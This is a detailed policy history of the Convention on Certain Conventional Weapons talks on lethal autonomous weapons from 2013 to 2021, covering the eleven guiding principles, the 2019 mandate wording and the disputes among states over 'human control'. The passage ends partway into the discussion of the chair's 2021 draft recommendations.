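# The 2019 CCW mandate on a normative and operational framework for autonomous weapons

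## The CCW talks and the eleven guiding principles, 2013 to August 2019

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 governments have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. In November 2019 the states party to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles on LAWS. They also gave a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) two years to agree recommendations on clarifying, considering and developing aspects of the "normative and operational framework" for these weapons. Nobody defined that phrase, and the states that accepted it wanted different outcomes. Some wanted a treaty, some wanted a softer commitment and some wanted nothing new, and they had held those positions for most of the previous six years.

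### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW consists of a framework convention, which covers general matters such as how states join, and annexed protocols, which contain the prohibitions. The treaty text, reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), lets each state choose which protocols to accept, as long as it accepts at least two when it joins. A protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it. The first three, from 1980, covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. Any state party (a "High Contracting Party" in the treaty) may propose another protocol.

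Protocol IV, which states adopted in 1995, is the nearest precedent for a ban on LAWS. It forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, cites it as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it, and two decades later the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) still recorded no confirmed use. The precedent is imperfect because Protocol IV covers one effect of one device, while autonomy is a matter of degree and can be present in some functions of a missile, ship or drone and absent from others.

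CCW bodies decide by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no state party objects. Under the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that year's CCW meeting, the GGE had to adopt its own report the same way. One objection can therefore stop a new protocol, a sentence in a report or a day of meetings. The group had ten days in 2018 and only seven in 2019. Ray Acheson, who followed the talks for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, blamed Russia alone for the cut in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further* (2019), and regards the consensus rule as effectively a veto. The rule can still be defended, because the treaty's preamble expresses the wish that every state join, "especially the militarily significant States", and a government with an advanced weapons programme has less to fear from a forum that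 cannot outvote it.

### From informal talks to a formal group

The subject of autonomous weapons came to the CCW from the UN Human Rights Council. In November 2013 the annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties decided to discuss it, and informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The mandate for the third meeting was nearly the same as the earlier ones. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning and killer robots* (2015), the only change was that the experts could now agree by consensus on recommendations for further work.

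They used that power in April 2016, under the German ambassador Michael Biontino, to recommend a formal group, open to all CCW states and to observers, that would "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" related to LAWS. The group would not negotiate anything, and it would not have to choose among the options. Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, found the mandate unambitious. Human Rights Watch (2016) wanted a sixth CCW protocol banning the weapons outright, but still thought the creation of a formal group crucial. Russia supported the recommendation, but two participants reported in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) that a Russian representative had said Russia might leave the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion.

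The Review Conference of December 2016 set up the GGE on these terms and appointed Amandeep Singh Gill of India to chair it. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin argue that the mandate was so loose because states still disagreed about what the problem was and so could hardly agree on the kind of remedy.

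The group found some common ground in its first year. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, the group concluded in 2017 that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to LAWS, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that its work should not hamper civilian research. All three points reappeared in the guiding principles.

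### The options on the table

The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) sorted the proposals for dealing with lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) into four categories, and Portugal added another idea in 2019.

A legally binding instrument, either a CCW protocol or a separate treaty, would have gone furthest. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate one that would "ensure meaningful human control over critical functions", which delegations generally understood to be selecting and engaging targets. Supporters of an instrument disagreed about what it should contain. By August 2019, 29 states wanted a prohibition, according to *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019), and many more wanted new law of some kind. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the March 2019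 session in a message that machines able to take lives without human involvement were "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant and should be prohibited by international law", as quoted by the Zurich ethics group ZHET (2019).

The legal argument for a treaty was that general rules cannot always replace specific ones. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports that a speaker compared LAWS with cluster munitions, for which IHL had not been enough until states wrote a treaty. Brazil feared that LAWS would weaken the idea that people are legally responsible for their choices. Human Rights Watch relied on the Martens clause, an old provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case.

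France and Germany preferred a non-binding political declaration. Their 2017 proposal would have affirmed that humans take the final decision to use force and keep control over autonomous weapons. A code of conduct and some means of keeping new technology under review might follow. Several delegations doubted that a non-binding text would suffice and were willing to treat it only as a step towards a protocol. Germany also sought a compromise on procedure. It proposed a 2019 mandate for the group to agree options for an "Outcome Document", without specifying what kind of document this would be.

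Some states pursued the more modest aim of improving weapons reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Argentina wanted states to improve these reviews and exchange information about them, and the European Union and the Netherlands wanted more transparency. Austria replied that reviews are national procedures conducted at each state's discretion, so they do not build international standards. Delegations also asked in 2018 whether a system that keeps learning would need a new review every time it changed itself, and iPRAW, a panel of scientists, argued in 2019 that functions based on machine learning are hard to review at all.

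Portugal suggested compiling the international law that already applies to autonomous weapons and identifying good practice. The model was the 2008 Montreux Document, which does this for private military companies. The compilation would create no new obligations. The chair's summary in the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) notes that it would resemble the code of conduct that might follow a political declaration.

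Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States argued that no further legal measures were needed because IHL already applied in full. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, a British campaigning association's account of the August 2018 session, adds South Korea to the list and says all five states strongly opposed even a political declaration. The United Kingdom also considered existing law sufficient and would not accept a negotiating mandate, but it was more willing to discuss how humans keep control of weapons in practice.

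The United States and Russia argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so improve compliance with IHL. In 2018 delegations heard about an anti-tank artillery weapon that had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two countries. A person chooses the target area, and the warhead then releases two munitions. Each can scan an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, and destroys itself if it finds no target. Nobody can recall the munitions after release, but the presenter argued that their precision made them less damaging to the surroundings than an ordinary explosive warhead. The example is good evidence that a weapon can be lawful without human supervision up to the moment of impact, but much weaker evidence about a system that searches a wide area for hours or changes its behaviour as it learns.

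The group observed that the options were not mutually exclusive. A state could improve its weapons reviews and still want a treaty. But moving from discussion to negotiation required the consent of the states that wanted no new measure, and in August 2018 the group recommended only that it meet again.

### The eleven principles

The group agreed on ten of the eleven principles at that August 2018 session, where it called them "possible guiding principles" and affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". A year later it dropped "possible", kept the reservation and inserted one new principle as (c), so the old (c) to (j) each moved down a letter. None of the eleven creates a legal obligation. They are cautious even as political language, since only (b), (d) and (e) say that something "must" happen and most of the others say "should".

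The most detailed criticism came from Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the weapons-review provision. Moyes went through the text line by line in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019).

Principles (a) and (e) restate existing law, so a government that accepts them takes on no new obligations. Under (a), IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS. Under (e), a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use, "in accordance with States' obligations". Moyes points out that no state had ever disputed (a), and that the wording of (e) ties the duty to its source in Additional Protocol I. A state outside that protocol could therefore accept (e) without conceding that customary law binds it to the full duty of review.

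Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should keep this in mind across a weapon's whole life cycle. Under principle (d), states are to ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Principle (c), added in 2019, covers human–machine interaction, on which the EU had asked for a further principle. This interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages, and it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. States should consider the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon as a whole when deciding the extent and quality of the interaction.

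Moyes thought (c) useful because it links what people do with a system to whether its use is lawful, but he called it a placeholder. It sets no minimum, and "operational context" might mean a particular attack or only that the system will operate at sea. A more fundamental problem with this group, according to the commentary, is that a chain of command may leave a commander formally accountable for a weapon with too much freedom of action for the commander to reasonably be called responsible for what it did. Neither (b) nor (d) addresses that case.

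Principles (f) and (g) cover safeguards. Under (f), a state acquiring weapons based on these technologies should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining the weapons. Under (g), risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. Both are ordinary good practice for almost any weapon. Moyes disliked the mention of terrorist groups, which brought a political label into a legal setting, but saw more promise in (g) than in most of the list because it is not tied to a particular treaty and its loose wording could cover unpredictable behaviour or harm that builds up over many attacks.

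The next three principles reflect the concerns of states wary of regulation. Under principle (h), states should consider using the new technologies to uphold compliance with IHL, an idea advocated mainly by the United States. Principle (i) says that policy measures should not treat the technologies as if they were human, and (j) that neither discussions nor measures should hamper peaceful uses of "intelligent autonomous technologies". Principle (h) drew the sharpest objection. Moyes argued that commanders can always comply with the law, since they can decline to attack, and that a better claim would be that some technologies reduce the risk to civilians compared with the weapons now in use. On (j), Moyes noted that the ban on blinding lasers had done no visible harm to civilian technology, but allowed that some states might have better reason to fear restrictions on their access to equipment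 with both civilian and military uses.

Finally, principle (k) calls the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the issue, one that seeks to balance military necessity against humanitarian considerations. It does not call the CCW the only suitable forum, so a state that accepted (k) could still pursue a treaty elsewhere.

One of Moyes's two complaints about the list as a whole was that it left out international human rights law, which governs much of the use of force outside armed conflict, such as in policing. The omission was deliberate. UNA-UK relays a report that the United States and Russia both objected in 2018 to text that would have made human rights law a guide for the work. The phrase "applicable international law" in (c) and (d) leaves some room for human rights law, though (d) limits this by referring to weapons "in the framework of the CCW".

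The other complaint was that the principles are instructions for making policy and cannot stand in for it. According to their opening words, they guide "the continued work of the Group", and (i) and (j) refer to policy measures as still to come. France and Germany, through a grouping called the Alliance for Multilateralism, had meanwhile put the same eleven principles under the heading of a political declaration, which in Moyes's view let them say they had delivered the declaration they promised. The EU also read the principles more generously. In a statement on the original ten, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, it said they were meant to guide how states act and encouraged governments to take them into account in national policy. The opening words support Moyes's reading, but several of the principles concern what a defence ministry does when it buys, tests and fields a weapon.

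Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin think there was real agreement beneath the principles, which they describe as a consensus that autonomy in weapons systems cannot be unlimited. This is not explicit in any principle, but it is a fair inference from (b), (c) and (d), which would be hard to reconcile with a weapon for whose use no human was accountable. Every government in the group had accepted those principles, including those opposed to any new measure. The agreement did not extend to how much autonomy is too much. The same two writers report that states could not agree on the type or degree of control required at each stage of a weapon's life.

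### How "human control" left the 2019 report

That disagreement was sharpest over the term "human control", which most states had used since the talks began. According to Gill's summary of the 2018 session, delegations generally viewed it as a core concept. On the evening of 19 August 2019, that year's chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, tabled a draft under which the group would still work towards common understandings of human control. Delegates adopted the final report shortly after three in the morning on 22 August, with the term removed except as part of the phrase "human command and control" in principle (d).

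Accounts differ on who removed the term. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin say the US delegation insisted on the deletion. Acheson lists the United States first but also names France, Russia and the United Kingdom, and says all four particularly opposed the term in the new principle (c). The two accounts are compatible, and under the consensus rule one determined delegation would have been enough to force the deletion.

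The United States and Australia argued that "control" could mean different and even contradictory things. The United States preferred "human judgement", in line with a Pentagon directive requiring that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Australia described a "system of control" comprising all the procedures by which its forces direct a weapon, from design and training to use. The chair's 2019 United Nations summary lists related objections without naming the states that raised them: many existing weapons do not allow real-time supervision, every weapon has a point after which nobody can intervene, and problems can arise between people and machines even where human control is complete.

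By Acheson's account, Russia also tried to strike out references to ethics and morality, and it insisted in the late-night session that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS, since many existing weapons already had it and it was not necessarily a problem. The French and British positions are harder to explain, because France's armed forces minister had said earlier in 2019 that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that could "escape any form of human control", and a British working paper of 2018 had "human control" in its title. Acheson's explanation is that these governments were funding the development of such weapons and wanted to keep the central concept out of the discussion. That spending gives them a motive, but it does not show that their objection to the term was insincere, and the chair's summary confirms that delegations had no shared understanding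 of what human control meant.

"Human judgement" was hardly more exact, because the Pentagon's wording leaves open which levels are appropriate. Defenders of "human control" conceded in 2018 that IHL does not mention it, but argued that it could be derived from the duty to comply with IHL when using force. Austria, Brazil and Mexico added that ethics, as well as law and military need, should determine the human role. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom proposed alternatives, including human responsibility, supervision, involvement and authority. The final report used "human–machine interaction" as the general term and included "elements of control and judgement" within it. Brazil and Costa Rica criticised the deletion.

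In the last hours of the session, the US delegation said it was open to discussing human control in the future, and Austria, Germany, Brazil and Chile answered that they expected it to be a main subject in 2020. The group recommended that the November meeting endorse the eleven principles. It let that meeting decide how many days the experts should meet over the next two years, and whether they could develop a framework or only clarify and consider one.

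## What the November 2019 meeting decided

The August session ended with one word of the GGE's next task, "development", still in brackets. The Meeting of High Contracting Parties, held in Geneva from 13 to 15 November 2019, kept the word, set the number of meeting days, at least for 2020, and endorsed the guiding principles.

### The dispute over "development"

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists eight drafts between 19 May and 22 August. The chair, Gjorgjinski, first tried to build on the guiding principles. The May draft grouped its conclusions under them, and the June draft included some conclusions as possible new principles.

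The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019), a coalition of 112 non-governmental organisations, criticised the June draft of the key recommendation at an informal consultation. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for the Way Forward*, delivered for the same coalition, addressed an August draft. In *Convergence?*, a study of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Beck (2019) quoted the version that went forward to the November meeting.

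| Stage | Wording | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | "work towards developing a framework"; also a "normative instrument" | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| August draft | "continue the clarification and development of normative and operational frameworks" | Human Rights Watch |
| Draft report after the August session | "clarification, consideration [and development] of aspects of the normative and operational framework" | Kayser and Beck |

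The June wording was the most ambitious, because an "instrument" is at least a document that states adopt, though the Campaign suspected this one would not be binding. By the end of August, the wording had dropped "instrument" and added "consideration" and "aspects of", and "development" was in dispute.

Russia led the opposition to the word "development". According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, it argued that the group had no right to change its own mandate and that any change should be left to the 2021 Review Conference. The objection had some basis, since a Review Conference had issued the 2016 mandate, but the group was only recommending a change. The decision lay with the annual meeting, which had already set the group's meeting days and appointed its chair for 2019. In the United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), dated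 five days before the meeting opened, Gjorgjinski urged the meeting to include "development" and reported "strong momentum toward consensus" on it.

Russia was also alone in wanting twenty meeting days over the two years, ten a year, and cited the convention's poor finances. Almost every other state wanted thirty, partly because the short 2019 session had pushed so much work into informal meetings. France complained that those meetings had no interpretation, which put some delegations at a disadvantage.

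The argument lasted until the final day. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* records seventeen Russian interventions during the adoption of the final report, compared with six by the United Kingdom and five by the United States. Some of these interventions probably concerned other subjects, such as incendiary weapons. Russia accepted "development", and the other states accepted ten days for 2020 and postponed the decision on 2021. This looks like a trade, but the outcome alone doesn't prove that anyone offered one.

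### The terms of the decision

The decision is in paragraph 31 of the meeting's final report, published in French as the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019). The states took note of the GGE's 2019 report and endorsed the eleven guiding principles, which they attached as an annex.

Endorsement raised the political standing of the principles, because the parties to the convention had now adopted by consensus what had been the conclusions of an expert group. It did not make the principles law, and nobody proposed to turn them into a protocol. The annexed text kept its reservation about future discussions, and the same decision allowed the experts to develop the principles further. A government that ignored them could expect criticism from other parties but would not, for that reason alone, have broken the convention.

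The group would meet for ten days in 2020 and for ten to twenty days in 2021, and the 2020 annual meeting would choose the exact number. This schedule depended on the convention's finances. Some states were behind with their contributions, and the November 2019 meeting told the UN secretariat to hold each year's spending below the average rate at which it had collected contributions over the previous three years. Late payment by a few governments could therefore reduce the experts' meeting time even if nobody objected to the meetings.

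The group had to do its work and adopt its reports by consensus. It would submit one report to the 2020 annual meeting and another to the 2021 Review Conference. Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia would chair the group in 2020, and the 2020 annual meeting would appoint a chair for 2021.

On substance, the states began by repeating the 2016 mandate almost word for word, including its instruction to consider all proposals, past, present and future. Under each agenda item, the group would examine legal, technological and military aspects and how they interact, taking ethics into account. The states recommended that delegations include experts in all three fields. Many delegations had wanted a separate working group for each field, but they could not agree on the details, so a single group continued to cover all three.

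Under the new part of the mandate, the group was to consider three things and use them as the basis for its recommendations on the framework: the guiding principles; the work on legal, technological and military aspects; and its own conclusions from 2017, 2018 and 2019. Including the earlier conclusions mattered to supporters of human control because the group had to consider reports written before that term was deleted, and a delegation that wanted to revive it could cite them.

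### The sentence on the framework

The group was to produce "consensus recommendations on the clarification, consideration and development of aspects" of the framework, according to the English text quoted by Acheson (2019) in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*. Acheson was writing before the UN released the final report and warned readers to check the wording. Brehm's commentary for Article 36, *Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, has "in relation to" instead of "on". The French version is more purposeful, calling for recommendations *visant à clarifier, examiner et développer* (that aim to clarify, examine and develop) the elements of the framework. Under the English wording, the group could meet its task by recommending something about development, such as more talks. English was the document's original language, so this looser version is the better guide to what delegations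 accepted.

The three nouns suited different governments. "Clarification" means spelling out what existing rules already require, so a state can support it without wanting new rules. Estonia, for example, told the group in March 2019 that it was not convinced a new treaty was needed, but that weapons with autonomous functions could create uncertainty about how to interpret and apply the law. "Consideration" does not commit anyone to producing anything. States fought over "development" because only it suggested that something new might be added to the framework. That addition could be a treaty rule, a political commitment or a list of good practices.

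The words "aspects of" narrowed the group's task, because it did not have to produce a complete framework. An agreed recommendation on testing or operator training would have counted as dealing with an aspect of the framework.

The definite article in "the normative and operational framework" also left room for disagreement, because it suggests that a framework already existed. States that thought IHL sufficient could say that this framework consisted of IHL, national weapons reviews and military procedures, while states that wanted a treaty could say that it had yet to be built. The June draft's wording, "developing a framework", had implied more clearly that the framework did not yet exist.

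The experts could make only "recommendations", not the final decision. Anything they agreed would go to the annual meeting and the Review Conference for consideration "as appropriate", and those bodies also decide by consensus. Any state could therefore block a proposal for new rules at either stage, and negotiations on the rules would begin only after the proposal had passed both.

Unlike the 2016 mandate, the 2019 mandate gave the experts a named subject for their recommendations, a list of materials to work from and a two-year timetable ending at a Review Conference. The word "possible" qualified the recommendations in 2016 and in the opening sentence of the 2019 task, but it is missing from the sentence on the framework, which suggests a somewhat firmer expectation of a result. Yet the mandate twice refers to the 2016 decision as the authority for the group's work, which made it easier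 for a reluctant state to regard the new wording as an elaboration of the old task.

The states did not authorise negotiations on an instrument. They did not define the framework or say whether it should be legal, political or technical, and they did not require any government to change how it develops or uses weapons. *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW*, LeGrone's short report in the journal *Arms Control Today*, gave most prominence to the fact that the parties could not agree to begin a formal process of creating a legal instrument.

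### Two fuller readings of the phrase

In his chair's summary, Gjorgjinski had offered the November meeting an interpretation of the framework. The normative part might "delineate the boundaries" on acceptable types and degrees of autonomy in weapons' critical functions. These boundaries could be prohibitions or exceptions, and they would be based on the human element in the use of force. The operational part might consist of sharing and setting out best practice, so that states designed, deployed and used weapons lawfully within those boundaries.

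This arrangement was skilful because it accommodated both governments that wanted limits and governments that wanted to exchange experience. It also put the two in a logical order, since good practice would apply only to weapons already judged acceptable. Gjorgjinski proposed a matching schedule, in which the group would spend two-fifths of its total days on legal, technological and military questions in 2020 and three-fifths on the framework in 2021, reserving the final fifth for negotiation.

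The mandate permits this reading but does not require it. A limit on autonomy is a norm, but so is a restatement of IHL or a commitment to carry out weapons reviews. In a statement of 19 August, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts that belongs to the Campaign, pointed out that "normative" could also cover ethical and moral norms, and complained that the legal status of the proposed framework was unstated (ICRAC, 2019). Paragraph 31 also does not require the group to agree on boundaries before doing the operational work. Because the group could deal with "aspects", it could recommend good practice without setting limits on autonomy.

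The summary's status is a further difficulty, because it gave the proceedings "from the Chair's point of view" and appeared as an addendum to the group's report. The November meeting took note of the report and its conclusions without mentioning the addendum, and it did not adopt the proposed schedule. Gjorgjinski, who had by then left the diplomatic post in Geneva, presented the report by video. The interpretation was also worded tentatively: the group "may" seek boundaries, "if possible".

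France and Germany had meanwhile found support outside the CCW for a stronger version of the phrase. On 26 September, at the UN General Assembly, foreign ministers from dozens of countries endorsed the Alliance for Multilateralism's declaration on LAWS, which had the eleven principles attached. According to the text that Article 36 reproduced, the ministers asked states to contribute to the "clarification and development of an effective and comprehensive normative and operational framework" through the GGE.

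The ministers' wording differed only slightly from the November mandate, but every difference made it more ambitious. The ministers included "development" while it was still in brackets in Geneva. They left out "consideration", wrote "an" where the CCW states would write "the", and asked for a comprehensive framework where the CCW would agree only to work on aspects. They also encouraged states to apply the principles worldwide and to expand them.

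Even this version did not specify a treaty. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020), written by two Human Rights Watch staff for the Campaign, lists Canada, Chile, France, Germany and Mexico among the countries whose ministers endorsed it. Chile and Mexico wanted a ban, while France did not support negotiating new international law. Their shared endorsement suggests that the phrase "effective and comprehensive" helped hold together a coalition that disagreed about legal form. It also shows how much support there was for doing more than clarifying existing law, although such a declaration could not bind the CCW.

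### Reactions in 2019

At the November meeting, by Wareham and Kantack's count, the vast majority of states that spoke on the subject again supported developing a framework, but for different purposes. Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Pakistan, Peru and others repeated their calls for a ban. China did too, but its proposed ban covered only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production. Ireland, Italy and Switzerland supported a political declaration. Russia and the United States still opposed both a binding instrument and political measures.

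The campaigners saw the breadth of this support as part of the problem. In June the Campaign had called the proposal to work towards a framework "weak and unambitious" and questioned the other recommendations. It asked why states would discuss best practice for weapons that, according to the CCW, did not yet exist, and what working groups could do without a clear goal. It also feared that governments would use soft measures to justify further investment in autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch added in August that nobody had explained what the frameworks were or when states would negotiate them. It argued that "constructive ambiguity" might help diplomats but would not satisfy a worried public.

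After the November meeting, Brehm criticised the mandate for leaving room for initiatives "pointing in radically different directions". Brehm wanted international rules, including a prohibition on using autonomous weapons against people and rules on the technology's design and operation. In the meantime, companies and investors looking for guidance had only the principles, which in Brehm's view neither committed states to particular behaviour nor set out how practice should change. Acheson described the outcome as the lowest common denominator and thought it dangerous to spend two more years exploring options while development of the weapons continued.

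Both also objected to how the states had reached agreement. Acheson reports that delegations negotiated the final report behind closed doors, which the CCW had never done before. Civil society could not attend, and delegates crowded into small rooms without interpretation while the plenary room stood empty. Several governments protested. Brehm describes talks running into the small hours without interpreters or microphones, and says delegates tended to take pride in this. The complaint matters because the meaning of an undefined phrase depends heavily on its drafting history, and these arrangements left little public record of what each state had understood by it.

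Before the final negotiations, Gjorgjinski defended the phrase in writing as "a hard-won space for consensus among many policy options" that stayed within the 2016 mandate. The critics did not really dispute that description, but they disagreed with him about whether such a space was worth having. Russia and the United States opposed any new instrument, so a mandate to negotiate one could not have passed, and the realistic alternatives were a weaker text or none. On that point the chair had the stronger argument. But the ambiguity that made agreement possible in 2019 gave no state a reason to change its position, and the group would still have to settle the question it had avoided, again by consensus.

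The critics' alternative was to pursue a treaty outside the CCW. The Campaign had warned in June that states wanting one would do so if the CCW refused to negotiate. Austria and Ireland had already moved discussion of the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities out of the CCW, and consultations on a political declaration opened on 18 November, three days after the meeting closed. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin saw a practical obstacle to a similar move for autonomous weapons. A separate process would need a state to lead it politically and help pay for it, and none of the technologically advanced military powers that wanted progress in the CCW had shown a clear interest in starting one.

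## Work under the mandate, 2020 to 2021

The group had ten meeting days in 2020 and planned to split them between sessions in June and August. The Covid-19 pandemic prevented both, and delegations spent much of the year arguing about how to meet.

According to Laura Bruun's SIPRI account of the 2020 talks, most states, including France and the United States, wanted to continue online or in a hybrid format. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected that delegations had unequal technology and worked in different time zones. Russia wanted no meetings until everyone could attend in person. The group settled on two five-day hybrid sessions. The first took place in September without Russia, but the group never held the second, planned for November. Gjorgjinski, the 2019 chair, had by then returned to replace Kārkliņš.

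Russia's absence weakened any results of the September session, because no one could assume that Russia shared the views expressed there. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a Russian paper from April 2021 on the status of the 2020 meetings.

Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, a Belgian ambassador, chaired the group in 2021. After an informal online exchange in the early summer, the group met in Geneva for 20 days, more than in any previous year: 3–13 August, 24 September–1 October and 2–8 December. The mandate allowed 20 to 30 formal days over the two years, and the group used 25. But more than ten months passed between the 2020 session and the first session of 2021, and the last session ended five days before the Review Conference opened.

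### The national commentaries

Before handing over the chair, Kārkliņš continued the discussion in writing. He invited governments to explain how they put the guiding principles into practice at the national level and to recommend what the group should say about the framework.

Bruun counts 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states parties, the Non-Aligned Movement (a large bloc of mostly developing countries) and civil society. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists more, with commentaries from 24 individual governments and a joint one from nine, seven of which had not written separately. These 31 governments, about a quarter of the convention's parties, included China, Israel, Russia and the United States.

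In September 2020 Kārkliņš published a paper on what the commentaries had in common, and identified six points:

- IHL applies to LAWS and regulates their use.
- The guiding principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle.
- States need national measures to ensure that they can use LAWS lawfully.
- Legal reviews must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of these technologies.
- The CCW remains the appropriate framework for the work.
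- States must still determine the type and extent of human involvement or control that the law requires.

Most of this stayed close to the principles. The last point was more useful because it identified the question they had left open. In *'Autonomous' weapons*, a paper for Article 36, Minor (2020) found it significant that states generally regarded this question as the main area for further work.

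Minor also found practical suggestions in the commentaries. At least fourteen mentioned limits on where or how long a system may operate, and at least fourteen mentioned technical features, such as the ability to supervise or recall a weapon, or to make it destroy itself. Switzerland proposed restricting a system's target profile (the characteristics it searches for) according to its surroundings. Minor wanted states to agree on principles of control before they discussed devices. A self-destruct mechanism, for example, may help limit how long a weapon operates, but it is only a means to that end.

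Governments disagreed about how much the principles had settled. Finland and France considered them ready for national use, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted more work on them. The US government's *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) called them a "cohesive framework" that could guide both states and the group, which implied that part of the normative and operational framework already existed. Human Rights Watch (2020) replied in September that the principles were insufficient to fulfil the group's mandate.

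States disagreed less over practice. Australia, Finland, Sweden and the United States recommended risk assessments, training and greater use of legal advisers. Chile and Switzerland complained that national weapons reviews lacked transparency. Brazil and a mostly European group still preferred the term "human control", while the United Kingdom and the United States now favoured "human–machine teaming".

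The group did not agree on a substantive report on its 2020 work. A chairperson's summary followed in April 2021. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists seven elements in the summary that might have formed a basis for consensus. One element would have required states to ensure that a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon and its use. This requirement would have given some content to principle (c), which Moyes had called a placeholder. The policy options in the summary were essentially the same as in 2019.

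### Proposals for the framework

The largest camp in 2021 wanted binding prohibitions and regulations. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay formed a Group of 6. By December, Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Palestine had joined, making it the Group of 13. In the autumn, when it had ten members, the group proposed a CCW protocol that would ban three kinds of weapon: fully autonomous systems, autonomous systems that target people, and systems that lack sufficient predictability, reliability, oversight or explainability. Brazil, Chile and Mexico proposed bans on systems that lack human control, make life-and-death decisions or leave nobody responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) counted at least twenty individual states, plus the Non-Aligned Movement, calling for new law at the September–October session.

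On 12 May 2021 the ICRC joined the calls for new binding rules. It recommended prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulating all others, for example by limiting them to targets that are military by nature. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that the ICRC's proposed limits on targets were legally feasible.

The ICRC also argued that if states disagree about what IHL permits, some will develop and use weapons that others consider unlawful. This argument is hard to dismiss because it does not depend on a gap in the law, and the group's own debates supported it. Bruun reports in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that Austria, Brazil and the ICRC held that IHL requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States answered that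 IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and again argued that autonomy could improve compliance.

Support also grew for a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some systems and regulate the rest. It appealed to states that disagreed about a treaty because it left the legal form of the rules open. Most supporters of a treaty already wanted both prohibitions and regulations. France and Germany wanted a political declaration with the same structure, which would rule out fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. According to Bruun, consensus seemed to emerge that rules should depend on how states use a weapon, and that the rules should prohibit any system that states cannot use in compliance with IHL. That prohibition added little, because using such a weapon is already unlawful.

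Other governments preferred non-binding good practice. The United States pushed hard for a code of conduct. Portugal again proposed its compilation of existing law and added that this would not rule out a treaty. Several opponents of a treaty took up Portugal's idea. Austria replied that academics and civil society had already done the work, and the Philippines called the compilation a "distraction". Russia opposed any new norms but was willing to accept a manual or a compendium.

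The case for restraint rested on the potential benefits of the weapons as well as the adequacy of IHL. Australia, France, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States warned to varying degrees that premature regulation could sacrifice military and humanitarian benefits.

### The chair's draft recommendations

Pecsteen circulated a first set of draft recommendations on 6 August, midway through the August session, and revised it in September. Moyes (2021), in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, welcomed the draft for organising the debate around prohibitions and regulations. But he argued that its central prohibition, on systems designed to operate "outside any framework of human command and control", would cover hardly any weapon that a military might build, because switching a weapon on is already a form of control.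 It would also permit a weapon that remained within the chain of command but whose effects its user could not predict. Moyes proposed asking whether users can understand a system, rely on it and limit it in time and space.

Bruun records objections to most parts of the proposed recommendations:

| Disputed point | Objection | States named |
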